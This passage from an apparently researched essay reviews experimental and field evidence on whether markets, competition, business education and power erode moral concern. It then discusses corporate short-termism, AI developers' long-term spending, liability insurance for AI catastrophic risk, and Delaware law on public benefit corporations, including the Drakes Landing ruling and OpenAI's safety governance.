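People in the mouse market could avoid causing harm only by not trading. Most real buyers and sellers can also trade something that costs more and does less damage. Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015), in *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, built this choice into a laboratory market. Firms could make a cheap product that harmed a third party or a more expensive one that reduced the harm, and consumers chose which to buy.

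In Switzerland, many consumers and firms kept choosing the less harmful product, and it sold at a higher price. This generally continued when the researchers added more competing sellers or gave consumers less information. In China, the harmful product was significantly more common, even though Chinese and Swiss participants showed similar concern for others when they made decisions outside the market. People in different societies can therefore behave differently under the same market rules, perhaps because they have different ideas about what is acceptable when they trade.

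In both countries, however, consumers showed less concern for third parties than people did when making a comparable choice alone. This is better evidence for the pessimistic view than the mouse experiment, and Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir cite it when they caution that their own result does not show that markets in general are harmless. FORRT's *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one successful repeat, which also found that participants were only slightly less willing to avoid harm when it was spread thinly over many people. This is mildly reassuring in the case of a company whose product could slightly harm millions of people, provided customers know about the harm and have an alternative.

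### Forty-five tests of one question

By 2020, researchers had studied competition and morality in many ways and got conflicting answers. They could not tell whether the conflicts came from chance, the choice of experiment, or journals' preference for striking results. In *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) tried to settle this by asking many teams to design their own tests of whether competition affects moral behaviour.

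The organisers received 95 designs and picked 50 at random, of which 45 went ahead. Each design compared a task with and without competition, paid participants real money and used no deception. The teams registered their analyses in advance. In January 2022, the organisers recruited 18,123 people online and assigned them at random to the designs, about 400 to each. The organisers reported all 45 results, so no team could drop a disappointing one.

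The designs varied widely. In one, people solved puzzles and earned 10 pence for each correct answer they reported. In the competitive version, they also won 70 pence if they reported a higher score than a randomly chosen rival. The researchers measured how much people exaggerated. In another design, groups of 25 moved sliders on a screen, and in the competitive version the fastest won £10. Everyone then chose how much of a separate 50 pence to give to charity. In a third, the best performers received only symbolic medals, and people could then spend a little of their own money to increase or reduce what others in their group received.

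Only some of these designs test formation. In the puzzle task, competition makes lying more profitable, so even a person whose values had not changed would have more reason to lie. In the slider task, the contest ends before the donation, so generosity cannot affect who wins. If people give less after competing, the contest has changed how they treat others. Moral conduct affected a person's chances of winning in 26 of the 45 designs and did not in the other 19. Huber and his colleagues found no clear difference between the two groups, but they had too few designs to detect a modest difference.

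On average, competition made behaviour worse by about 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.14), less than half the 0.2 that researchers usually call a small effect. If scores follow bell curves, a random person from the competitive group would behave worse than a random person from the other group about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if competition made no difference.

Even this may be a slight overestimate. In four designs, people dropped out of the two versions at different rates, which can distort a comparison. Allowing for those four reduced the average to about −0.07. The half of the designs that other teams rated more informative gave no clear evidence of harm on their own, although the ratings did not reliably predict a design's result.

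The results varied far more than chance would produce. When the organisers analysed all the designs in the same way, seven showed at least suggestive evidence that competition worsened behaviour, two showed similar evidence that it improved behaviour, and 36 were inconclusive. After removing chance variation, the true effects had a standard deviation of about 0.17, twice the size of the average effect. If the true effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in about three out of ten reasonable designs.

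For this reason, a single experiment provides very little evidence about competition in general. Adding participants makes the result for one design more precise, but even with unlimited participants, a design chosen at random could give a result anywhere from −0.42 to +0.25. Likewise, the mouse market and the study that failed to find a market effect with leprosy donations may each be right about their own setting while providing very little evidence about markets in general.

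Huber and his colleagues could not identify why the effects varied. The type of moral behaviour, the presence of a cash prize, and whether bad behaviour helped people win together explained only about 6% of the variation in true effects. The study also covered only short online tasks with strangers for small sums. An executive's bonus can be thousands of times larger, and she may compete with the same people for years. The effect on her could be much larger than the average, or in the opposite direction if she values her reputation with those people.

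Medical Xpress' *Does competition make us less moral?* describes how one of the teams had pairs of people play a number-guessing game and then take a separate test of honesty. When the team later compared winners with losers, it found that losers' honesty had fallen by 0.34 standard deviations, while winners' had not changed. The team had not planned this comparison, and no one had yet repeated it. When researchers examine many subgroups after seeing the data, one may stand out by luck.

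Studies disagree about whether winning a competition makes people more likely to cheat afterwards. *Winning a competition predicts dishonest behavior* (Schurr and Ritov, 2016) reported that winners cheated more than losers in a later, unrelated task, possibly because winning made them feel entitled. *Does Competitive Winning Increase Subsequent Cheating?* (Colman, Pulford and colleagues, 2022) described a preregistered attempt to replicate that result. According to Lab Manager, the experiment, which had 259 participants, did not replicate it. People with a strong sense of fairness cheated less, whether they had won or lost.

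Top executives have mostly won their contests for promotion. If Schurr and Ritov had been right, promotion might make people less honest. If only losers become dishonest, the problem would lie with people who missed out on promotion, or perhaps with the leaders of firms that are falling behind.

### Competition outside the laboratory

When a garage passes a car that should fail its emissions test, the driver avoids a repair bill and the garage keeps a customer, but everyone nearby breathes the fumes. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages in New York State. Garages with more local competitors passed cars at considerably higher rates and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed.

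That second result suggests why competition matters. An inspector who disapproves of cheating still loses business if he is strict and a nearby garage is lenient. This pressure can change what he does without changing his character, so the result is better evidence that markets constrain people than that they shape their character. The researchers did not assign competitors to garages at random, and busy areas may differ from quiet ones in other ways. Still, drivers leave after a failed test, as one would expect if competition put pressure on inspectors.

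A study of small societies gives a more favourable picture of markets. For *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (2010), Henrich, Ensminger and colleagues had people in 15 populations, from hunter-gatherers to wage workers, divide money with an anonymous person. They measured market involvement by how much of their food people bought rather than grew, hunted or gathered. Populations that bought more of their food tended to make fairer offers.

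This fits the gentle-commerce view, but the evidence is correlational, as Bartling and colleagues note. People who already treat strangers fairly may find it easier to trade, in which case fairness would lead to markets. The study also did not measure concern for distant people, because the person receiving the offer came from the same community.

Both studies could be right. A garage owner may be fair to his customers and still let them pollute, since leniency is one way to treat them well.

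In *Business Culture and Dishonesty in the Banking Industry*, Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014) tested whether banking culture makes people less honest. They recruited 128 employees of a large international bank and asked half about their jobs and half about everyday matters such as watching television. Each employee then tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results, knowing which outcomes could earn them $20. Those asked about everyday matters reported 51.6% wins, close to chance, while those asked about their jobs reported 58.2%. Employees in other industries showed no such increase.

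Participants were randomly assigned their questions, so the difference cannot come from dishonest people choosing banking. But it is less than one extra winning toss in ten, and the sample was fairly small and came from one bank. Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019), in *Heterogeneity in Banker Culture and Its Influence on Dishonesty*, ran the test with bank employees in the Middle East and the Asia-Pacific region and found no significant increase in dishonesty when they thought about work.

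The original result may have been a fluke, or that bank may have had an unusually bad culture. If the culture was the cause, the blame would fall on that firm rather than on banking or the profit motive, since the other banks were also trying to make money. Banks also decide whether to let researchers in, and those with the most to hide have reason to refuse.

### Business education

Managers' training seems to affect how they share money with their staff. In *Eclipse of Rent-Sharing*, Acemoglu, He and le Maire (2022) followed firms in the United States and Denmark after a manager with a business degree took over. Within five years, wages had fallen by about 6% in the American firms and 3% in the Danish ones, relative to similar firms. Workers' share of the firms' income also fell, by about five percentage points in the United States and three in Denmark. Output, investment and employment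 grew no faster than in similar firms, so workers did not give up pay in return for a more successful firm.

The researchers traced the cause to whether managers shared extra profit with workers. When foreign demand for a firm's exports rose, managers without business degrees passed some of the extra profit on to workers, while managers with business degrees did not. Managers with business degrees were also no better at turning the higher demand into sales.

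Firms might appoint managers with business degrees when they already plan to cut pay. The researchers therefore looked at cases where the previous manager had retired or died, because firms have less choice over when those changes happen. People who care little about workers might also be more likely to study business. To account for this in Denmark, the researchers studied people who took a business degree partly because of role models they happened to know, rather than because of their own attitudes. The effect on wages remained, which suggests that the education itself changes how managers behave.

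This is the clearest evidence of formation among people who run companies. It also supports premise 3, that different leaders in the same post make different choices. It is hard to reconcile with the view that competition leaves them no choice, because firms whose managers shared profits with workers did just as well on output and growth. But a manager who keeps wages down is not necessarily cold. He may feel uncomfortable about the result but have learned that his job is to serve shareholders. If so, teaching managers something different could change their conduct without changing how much they feel for others.

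### Power and empathy

A popular version of the formation argument is that power itself damages empathy. In *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, Galinsky, Magee and colleagues (2006) asked some people to write about a time they had power over someone, and others about a time someone had power over them. Each person then drew a letter E on their forehead. Those who had recalled having power were nearly three times as likely to draw it as they would read it themselves, which made it backwards to anyone facing them. The researchers took this as a sign that powerful people are less inclined to see things from another person's point of view.

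*Many Labs 3* (Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues, 2016) repeated the experiment on a larger scale, with students at about 20 universities, and found practically no effect. In any case, the experiment measured whether people take another person's visual point of view, which is closer to cognitive empathy than to empathic concern.

*Power, Distress, and Compassion* (Van Kleef, Oveis and colleagues, 2008) came closer to measuring concern. Pairs of strangers told each other about events that had caused them great suffering. Listeners who generally felt more powerful reported less distress and less compassion. But the researchers measured this sense of power with a questionnaire rather than changing it experimentally, so people who feel less for others may find it easier to gain power, or to feel that they have it.

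Neither kind of study resembles running a large organisation. Recalling a time when one had power takes a few minutes, but a chief executive may spend ten years among people who depend on her approval and rarely contradict her. A decades-long study of promotion could also show whether this experience reduces leaders' concern for others, if psychologists measured that concern again after each promotion and compared the leaders with equally ambitious candidates who narrowly missed out.

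## Whether markets reward short-term profit over long-term concern

Listed companies seem to give up some long-run value to meet quarterly profit targets. The cost to their owners looks modest, though, and there is little evidence that investors want companies to do this. Premise 4, that markets reward short-term profit over long-term concern, is better supported if "concern" means concern for people outside the company.

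### Impatience and disregard for outsiders

An invented example shows the difference between the two faults. A company sells a product that will do 1,000 worth of harm in 15 years. Lawsuits, fines and lost customers will cost the company 100 of that, and other people will bear the rest. The company could prevent all of the harm by spending 150 now.

Money invested today would earn a return, so the company has to discount a loss of 100 in 15 years before comparing it with spending 150 today. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the later loss is worth about 24 today (100 divided by 1.1 to the fifteenth power), so the company won't spend 150 to avoid it.

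If the company's investors require a return of 10%, this decision is not short-termist, because 10% is the company's cost of capital. The company would be short-termist if it used a higher rate, such as 15%. The table shows the present value of the company's share of the harm at several discount rates.

| Discount rate | If the company bears 10% of the harm | If it bears all of the harm |
|---|---|---|
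| 15% | 12 | 123 |
| 10% | 24 | 239 |
| 3% | 64 | 642 |
| 0% | 100 | 1,000 |

If the company bears only 10% of the harm, prevention isn't worthwhile for it, however patient it is. Even if it valued the distant future as highly as today, it would be spending 150 to save 100. At its ordinary discount rate of 10%, the company would need to bear about 63% of the harm before prevention paid, so it will pay for prevention if it has to bear the whole harm.

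Impatience can still matter. A company that bears all the harm but discounts at 15% would refuse to spend 150 to avoid a future loss it values at 123 today. If prevention cost only 50, a company bearing 10% of the harm would refuse at a discount rate of 10% but agree at 3%. So patience helps when precautions are cheap, or when the company will pay for most of the damage.

### What finance chiefs say they would do

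Listed American companies report their profits every quarter, and analysts publish forecasts beforehand. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, asked 401 finance executives what their companies might do if profits seemed likely to miss the target. About 80% said they would cut spending on areas such as research, advertising and maintenance. About 55% said they would delay a new project, even if that slightly reduced the company's value.

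The researchers then described a project that would return 16% a year to a company whose capital cost 12%, with no extra risk. Analysts expected the company to earn $1.90 a share. If the project would cut earnings from $2.00 to $1.90, which still met the forecast, the executives put the chance of going ahead at 80% on average. If it would cut earnings from $1.90 to $1.80, the average fell to 59%. The project was equally good in both cases, so the 21-point difference came from missing the forecast.

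In the survey's most famous result, 78% of executives said they would sacrifice value to make earnings smoother from one period to the next. *Does a Long-Term Orientation Create Value?* (Flammer and Bansal, 2017) misreports this figure as the share who would reject a worthwhile project to avoid missing a target.

Only about 10% of the executives approached took part, and their answers about a hypothetical quarter may differ from what they would do in a real one. The few dozen respondents from private companies also answered much like the rest, with 86% saying they would cut spending and 59% saying they would delay a project. If stock market pressure were the whole explanation, these executives should have been less willing to do either.

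The executives said investors expect any healthy company to be able to find another cent or two of profit, so a small miss looks like a sign of hidden trouble and the share price can fall sharply. Many of them saw sacrificing long-term value as the lesser evil. Rajgopal, one of the researchers, said in Duke's Fuqua School of Business' *Three of Four Financial Executives Willing to Sacrifice Shareholder Value* that finance chiefs dislike the system but have to go along with it or risk their jobs. On this account, executives could make the cuts without lacking empathy or even patience.

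Companies' actual behavior may be less damaging than what the executives described. When two brokerages merge, the mix of analysts covering a company changes, which can move the average forecast for reasons unrelated to the company. Shore (2023), in *Living up to Analyst Expectations*, used these mergers to isolate the effect of forecasts and found that reported profits moved one for one with them. Most of the adjustment came from accruals, the accounting entries that determine when a company counts its income and costs. Shifting income between quarters does less long-run harm than cancelling research, although Shore finds that investors see these accruals as costly to the company.

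Only 8% of executives in the survey said they would alter accounting assumptions. Graham and his colleagues ran the survey in the aftermath of Enron's accounting fraud, and they acknowledge that executives may have been more willing to admit to cutting spending than to adjusting the books.

### Whether listed companies invest too little

To estimate the effect of the stock market, *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, 2014) matched listed American firms with private ones of similar size in the same industry. Private firms usually have a few owners, who often run the business themselves and cannot easily sell their shares. From 2002 to 2011, the private firms added fixed assets such as buildings and machinery worth 6.8% of their total assets each year, compared with 3.7% for the listed firms. The private firms' investment also responded 4.4 times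 as strongly to sales growth, which the paper used as a sign of good opportunities.

The details fit short-termism better than the idea that private owners waste money on expansion. The gap in responsiveness was wider in industries where share prices react more to earnings news, and there was no gap where prices don't react. Some firms went public without raising new money, so only their ownership changed. Afterwards they invested less, and their investment became less responsive to opportunities.

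The matched listed firms were mostly small, and the data did not show what private firms spent on research. The largest tenth of listed firms responded to investment opportunities more strongly than the private firms did, so the result may not apply to companies like Microsoft or Alphabet. Asker and his colleagues also cite a study of manufacturers whose owners took them off the stock market. If being listed had been holding these firms back, their productivity might have been expected to improve, but it did not.

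Executive pay provides another test. Chief executives often receive shares they cannot sell until a set date, when the shares "vest". An executive with many shares about to vest has a personal reason to want a high share price that quarter. Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2012), in *Equity Vesting and Investment*, found that companies' spending on research and equipment grew more slowly in such quarters. A one-standard-deviation increase in vesting shares and options went with an annualised drop in investment growth of 0.2% of the company's assets, or about 11% of the average investment rate.

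Companies had granted the shares several years earlier, so the amount vesting in a given quarter is unlikely to depend on the opportunities available at the time. An executive's character also does not change with her vesting dates. This suggests that the pay contract explains the result, rather than the kind of person who becomes chief executive, although someone less interested in money might respond less to the same contract.

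Cancer research shows that apparent impatience can have other causes. Clinical trials of drugs for late-stage cancer take less time than trials of early treatment or prevention, partly because researchers can tell sooner whether patients live longer. Budish, Roin and Williams conclude in *Do firms underinvest in long-term research?* that private companies favour the shorter projects to a degree that harms society. Short-termism is one possible cause. The other is the patent system. A patent's length is fixed, so a quick trial leaves the manufacturer more time to control the drug, as Manufacturing Chemist's *Pharma companies 'underinvest' in long-term cancer research, study finds* explains.

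Suppose a company files a 20-year patent just before testing begins. A five-year trial leaves 15 years of protected sales, while a 15-year trial leaves five. Even a perfectly patient company would prefer the short trial, because once the patent expires, rivals can copy the drug and most of its value goes to them and to patients. This is a positive externality, and the company underinvests because it cannot keep enough of the benefit. Budish and his colleagues analyse remedies including research subsidies and changes to patents, neither of which requires more patient managers.

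Terry (2023), in *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism*, compared firms that just met analysts' profit forecasts with firms that just missed them, using data on about 1,500 listed American firms from 1990 to 2018. Research spending grew 4.4 percentage points more slowly at the firms that just met forecasts, and their patents also grew more slowly over the next four years. Their managers earned 3.6% more and were less likely to leave the following year. Terry cautions that these differences do not prove cause and effect, since the two groups of firms may differ in other ways.

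He then built a model of the whole economy to estimate the pressure's overall effect. In the model, managers enjoy running large research programmes and would spend too much on them if left alone. Boards respond by penalising missed profit targets, which makes the average firm about 1% more valuable. But other companies learn from a firm's research, and customers benefit from it. When every firm cuts back on research, annual American growth is about 0.05 percentage points lower, and people's welfare is about 1% lower.

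In this model, the pressure that critics call short-termism makes shareholders richer, so it is not short-termism in the strict sense of giving up long-run value. The harm falls on outsiders, who lose the benefits of the research that companies cut. But this result assumes that managers would otherwise spend more on research than is best for shareholders. If they would spend the right amount or too little, profit targets would hurt shareholders as well.

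### Whether investors are the impatient ones

Flammer and Bansal studied votes on 808 shareholder proposals to tie executives' pay to long-term results (Wall Street Journal, 2016). They focused on close votes, because a company where such a proposal gets 50.1% should be much like one where it gets 49.9%, apart from the outcome. On the day of the vote, share returns were 1.14% higher at companies where the proposal narrowly passed than at companies where it narrowly failed.

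If shareholders mainly wanted quick profits, share prices should have fallen when the proposals passed. Profits dipped slightly the following year before rising later, and the companies spent more on research and produced more patents. This suggests that managers had been less patient than their shareholders. The finance chiefs' complaint about the market could still be right, because investors who want long-run value may still punish a missed forecast. They can't see inside the company and have to judge it by its reported results.

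The companies' ratings for social performance also rose, especially for their treatment of employees and the environment. So patience benefited some people besides the shareholders, as it would in the invented example if prevention cost 50. A company also deals with its employees every day and benefits over time from good relations with them. The study covers companies that attract activist shareholders, most of which are large companies, and its results may not hold for others.

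The best-known sceptics think short-termism is a much smaller problem than critics claim. Mark Roe, a law professor at Harvard, points out that American companies' research spending has risen relative to the economy over the decades in which short-termism was supposed to be getting worse. Investors have also paid high prices for technology companies such as Amazon long before they earned much profit. Steven Kaplan, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, notes that critics have made the same complaint since around 1980. If they had been right, he argues, corporate profits should have suffered by now, and private investment funds should have made exceptional returns by backing the long-term projects that listed companies neglected. Corporate profits have instead been high by historical standards.

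These are good reasons to doubt that short-termism has badly damaged the economy, but they are weaker evidence against a small effect. Terry's estimate of 0.05 percentage points a year would lower output by only 0.25% over five years, which would be very hard to see in national statistics. Companies that invest badly can also keep their profits high if they face little competition.

Roe argues that people often blame short time horizons for harms such as pollution, when the real cause is that the polluter doesn't pay for the damage. Terry agrees on this point, which matters most for premise 4.

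### Long-term spending on AI

AI developers spend heavily on projects that may not pay off for years. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by 30 June 2026, according to the newsletter thezvi's account of the prospectus the company published that year before selling shares to the public. It still held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, so it had used up only about $9.4 billion.

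Most of the spending is still to come. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* puts the company's computing contracts it cannot cancel at roughly $500 billion, some lasting ten years. They include $120.5 billion for a SpaceX subsidiary, $114.5 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft. Estimates of the total depend on what is counted. The newsletter gives about $800 billion and also quotes a Wall Street Journal figure of about $450 billion.

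Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026. At that rate, $500 billion would be about 15 years' revenue. A company interested only in this year's profit would not sign such contracts, and investors who insisted on quick profits would not have supplied the money. Geoffrey Hinton's remark that short-term profits drive AI research is therefore hard to reconcile with how developers spend.

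This evidence is limited because investors need little patience to back a company growing as fast as Anthropic, whose revenue had been only $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025. An early investor can also sell at a large gain once the shares are public, long before anyone knows whether the ten-year contracts were wise. Some backers may therefore be seeking a short-term profit, even if the company is planning for the long term.

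Long-term contracts can also create short-term pressure. Anthropic has to pay for the computing power whether or not it uses it, while many of its customers can leave at any time. Its five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If sales stalled, managers would need money quickly, and delaying a product for more safety tests would become harder to afford. (Rivals add to this pressure, whatever the company's own finances.)

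This spending does not make the company responsible for more of the harm it might cause. The prospectus warns that advanced AI "could pose catastrophic or existential risks to society" if companies do not handle it responsibly. Shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares, and a catastrophe could easily do more damage than that to the rest of the world. The newsletter points out that if AI killed everyone, Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically. An investor choosing between them therefore has no financial reason to consider that outcome, so market prices don't reward the company for making it less likely.

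Leaders and investors would die in such a catastrophe too, so they have more at stake than money. But someone who considers only her own life and her family's has a much weaker reason to avoid the risk than someone who considers everyone's. She might accept a 1% chance of disaster in return for great wealth, or for a chance that AI would cure a disease she has. The other eight billion people would face the same 1% without agreeing to it. Premise 3 still matters here because greater concern for strangers might change her decision, while a longer time horizon would not.

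### Making companies pay for the harm

In the invented example, liability solved the problem because the company could afford to pay. Suppose instead that the company owns only 400. Even if the law holds it responsible for the full 1,000, it can lose no more than 400, which is worth 96 today at a rate of 10%, so it still won't spend 150 on prevention. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists this among the reasons liability alone may not make AI developers careful enough.

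Trout proposes insurance as a remedy. An insurer that would have to pay for a disaster can charge the company a premium now, raise it if the company is careless, and refuse cover if the company skips certain tests. The premium puts the risk of a harm 15 years away into this year's accounts, where even an impatient manager will notice it. But an insured company has less to lose and may take less care, so insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's checks more than make up for this.

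Trout argues that insurance should be most useful for catastrophes that hit people other than the company's customers, a group the gentle-commerce argument does not cover. Trout recommends a law requiring the main AI developers to insure against catastrophic risks, ideally through a specialised insurer that they own jointly, and doubts that such an insurer would emerge without the law. Trout works for a company that insures AI, which has an interest in the idea, but says the company did not fund the research.

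Insurance also has a limit, since no insurer could pay for a disaster that wrecked the world economy. For harm on that scale, the threat of paying damages afterwards gives companies too little reason to be careful, so governments would have to require precautions in advance.

Where the damage is smaller and the victims can sue, the company may eventually have to pay for it, but this can take years. In August 2026, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over children's safety. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, Meta had spent years resisting shareholder activists who tried to raise the issue at its annual meetings.

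Shareholder pressure for quick profits does not obviously explain Meta's conduct. Mark Zuckerberg, its founder and chief executive, controls most of the votes, so other shareholders could not have forced him to put quarterly profits first. The activists who asked for more care were themselves shareholders.

Even if Meta's managers had foreseen the whole $18 billion bill ten years before it came due in 2026, at a discount rate of 10% they would have counted it as only about $6.9 billion. They would have compared that with the cost of safer products and the advertising revenue they might lose. If Meta earned more than this from the disputed practices, resisting the activists was profitable even after the settlement, and a more patient company might have made the same choice.

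The settlement may still influence other companies. An executive who argues for protecting children can now show her board a figure of $18 billion, where before she had to rely on conscience or on guesses about future lawsuits. Someone arguing for precautions against an AI catastrophe has no such figure, and the company would never have to pay damages for a large enough catastrophe.

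## What the law requires of directors towards shareholders

Company law puts little direct pressure on AI developers to release products quickly. The directors of an ordinary American company must ultimately serve its shareholders, but judges rarely overrule their decisions about how to do that, and directors can easily defend delaying a release for safety. OpenAI and Anthropic have also adopted legal forms that let their boards put other people's interests first. Joel Bakan was right that the law gives an ordinary company a selfish purpose, but courts leave its directors much more freedom than he implies.

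### Where the belief in a duty to maximise profit comes from

The most quoted case is *Dodge v. Ford Motor Company*, which the Michigan Supreme Court decided in 1919. The company had more than $50 million in cash, and Henry Ford, who owned most of the shares, had stopped paying special dividends. He wanted to cut the price of his cars and build an enormous new plant. John and Horace Dodge, who owned a tenth of the company and were making cars of their own, sued for their share of the money. Ford could have argued that cheaper cars would increase profits later, but he gave the judges the impression that he thought the company had made too much money and should share it with workers and customers. The court said that a company exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders" and ordered Ford Motor to pay about $19 million in dividends.

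People who cite the case often leave out that the judges refused to stop the company's expansion, because they did not consider themselves business experts. Henry Ford also controlled the company and was withholding money from partners who might use it to compete with him. A court has less reason to intervene when a company with thousands of shareholders pays for more safety tests.

Delaware, the legal home of most large listed American companies, has a similar case from 2010, *eBay v. Newmark*. Craigslist, a classified advertising site, ran most of its advertisements for free. eBay owned about 28% of Craigslist and had started a competing site. Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster, who held the other shares, used their control of the board to dilute eBay's stake and to make it harder for anyone to buy control after they died. They said they were protecting Craigslist's culture of public service.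 The judge struck down most of these measures, because directors of a for-profit company must "promote the value of the corporation for the benefit of its stockholders". But he did not order Craigslist to charge for its advertisements, which eBay had not asked him to do.

In both cases, the directors lost after telling the court, more or less openly, that they were pursuing something other than shareholders' benefit. Neither court ordered the company to run its business more profitably.

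### How much room an ordinary board has

Under the *business judgment rule*, Delaware judges presume that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. A shareholder who wants to overturn a decision usually has to show that the directors had a conflict of interest, were grossly negligent in gathering information, or gave away the company's assets for nothing. Gross negligence in this setting is close to recklessness, according to Mondaq.

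Suppose the board of an ordinary AI company can release a model in March or hold it until September for more tests. Waiting would cost the company $3 billion in sales. Engineers think there is a 5% chance that the model would help someone carry out a major cyberattack if released in March, which would cost the company $40 billion in lawsuits and lost customers. The expected loss from an attack is $2 billion, less than the cost of waiting, so on these figures the board should release the model in March.

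The board could still choose September with little legal risk. The delay pays for itself if the chance of an attack is above 7.5%, and no engineer can estimate that chance precisely enough to show it is lower. A judge would not redo the calculation. The directors would be in trouble only if they recorded that the delay would make shareholders poorer on any reasonable estimate and that they chose it for humanity's sake, which directors with competent lawyers do not do.

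The rule protects a careless decision almost as well. If the same board released the model in March after reading the engineers' report, shareholders would also find it hard to win a lawsuit. Delaware courts do require directors to make some effort to monitor the dangers most central to their business. In 2019, the state's supreme court let shareholders sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, because the board seemed to have no system for overseeing food safety. A board that has such a system and reads the reports it produces has usually met this requirement.

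Directors of an ordinary company must still consider only the shareholders' financial interests, according to National Law Review, so harm to other people counts only to the extent that it eventually costs the company money. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), James McRitchie, who owned shares in Meta and many other companies, argued that Meta's directors should consider the damage its products do to the rest of the economy, because shareholders like him pay for it through their other investments. A Delaware court dismissed his claim, holding that directors owe their duty to shareholders as owners of that one company.

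The duty becomes stricter when a company is for sale. In *Revlon v. MacAndrews & Forbes* (1986), the directors of the cosmetics company Revlon had favoured one bidder over another, partly to protect people who held the company's debt. The Delaware Supreme Court ruled that once directors have decided to sell control of a company, they must seek the best price for its shareholders. They can then no longer reject the highest bidder because they think he would be reckless with the product.

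Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, uses Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter as an example in an Associated Press article republished by Boston 25 News. He argues that Musk's offer was so high that the directors would have breached their duty by refusing it, even if they had thought him unfit to run a public forum. This somewhat overstates the law, because Delaware courts have let boards refuse to sell at all. But directors who turn down a very high offer face angry shareholders, who can vote them out.

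### What changes in a public benefit corporation

Delaware created the *public benefit corporation* (PBC) in 2013. A PBC is still a for-profit company. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* provisions, it has to name at least one specific public benefit in its certificate of incorporation, the founding document that sets out its purpose and its shareholders' rights. Its directors must then balance three interests:

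1. the shareholders' financial interests;
2. the best interests of people materially affected by what the company does;
3. the public benefit named in the certificate.

The statute does not rank or weight these interests. Under its *safe harbour*, directors have met their duties to the company and its shareholders if they were informed, had no conflict of interest, and made a decision that was not so bad that no person of sound judgment would approve it. Owning shares does not by itself count as a conflict. Unless the certificate provides otherwise, directors without a conflict who fail to balance the interests have not acted in bad faith or disloyally, so a company can usually protect them from paying damages.

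If the AI company in the example were a PBC, its directors could openly record that they had chosen to wait until September because outsiders would be safer, even though shareholders would be poorer. They could also release the model in March if they had considered all three interests and decided that customers' need for it outweighed the danger. The safe harbour covers both decisions, so a PBC's directors are allowed to be careful but have very little obligation to be.

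People the company might harm cannot enforce the balance, because directors owe them no duty under the statute. Only shareholders can sue, and those who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. For a company worth $1 trillion, 2% would be $20 billion, so going public reduces the value of the shares needed to sue by a factor of 10,000. A small investment fund could then own enough shares to sue, whether it cares about safety or thinks the company is too cautious.

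A PBC must report to its shareholders at least every two years on how well it has served its public benefit and the people it affects. The board chooses the objectives and the measures. The company need not publish the report or have an outsider check it unless its own rules require it. Some PBCs volunteer for certification by B Lab, a non-profit, as CNA explains. Legal uncertainty has deterred other companies from becoming PBCs, including the online marketplace Etsy, which gave it as one reason for not converting in 2017.

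### The Drakes Landing ruling

On 29 July 2026, Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears company law cases, reduced this uncertainty in *Drakes Landing Associates v. Tilden Park Capital Management*. The case concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students. MPower's loan agreements required it to hold at least $17 million in cash by the end of January 2025, and it had failed to raise the money from new investors.

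Two of its lenders, Tilden Park and King Street, already owned about a quarter of the shares and held about $109 million of the company's debt. They offered $20 million in return for the right to convert that debt into shares at $2.25 each, about a seventh of the price at the company's last valuation in 2021. Full conversion would give them nearly 85% of the company. A committee of three independent directors hired its own lawyers and a financial adviser, looked for better offers and approved the deal without a shareholder vote. The minority shareholders sued, saying the directors should have got a better price.

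The court held that the *Revlon* duty does not apply to a PBC, since a duty to think only about price would conflict with the duty to balance three interests. It then dismissed the case under the safe harbour. The shareholders had conceded that the committee was independent. They complained that it had not searched hard enough for a better deal, but did not address the other two interests the committee had to weigh. MPower also received money that it urgently needed, so the directors had not given the company away.

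The court left open whether judges should look more closely at a PBC board's decision to sell control. It suggested that they might apply what it called "PBC enhanced scrutiny", asking whether the directors had balanced the interests reasonably. If later courts adopt this, a board that sold an AI company to a careless buyer might have to explain how it weighed the danger to the public.

Under the ruling, an AI developer that is a PBC can refuse the highest bidder on safety grounds. The ruling gives less reason to expect that the law will make a PBC careful, because the board won without having to show that students were better off, and the main beneficiaries were two lenders. No court has yet had to decide whether a PBC took too much risk with the public's safety for profit.

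### OpenAI's rule for safety decisions

The non-profit OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI's business, OpenAI Group, which is a PBC. The Foundation appoints all of the business's directors and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware demanded a stricter rule than the PBC statute contains. On safety and security issues, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do) benefits all of humanity. They "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest" (Delaware News, 2025).

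The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) confirms that the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not sit on the business's board. OpenAI must also publish a report on its mission every year, which is more than Delaware requires of a public benefit corporation.

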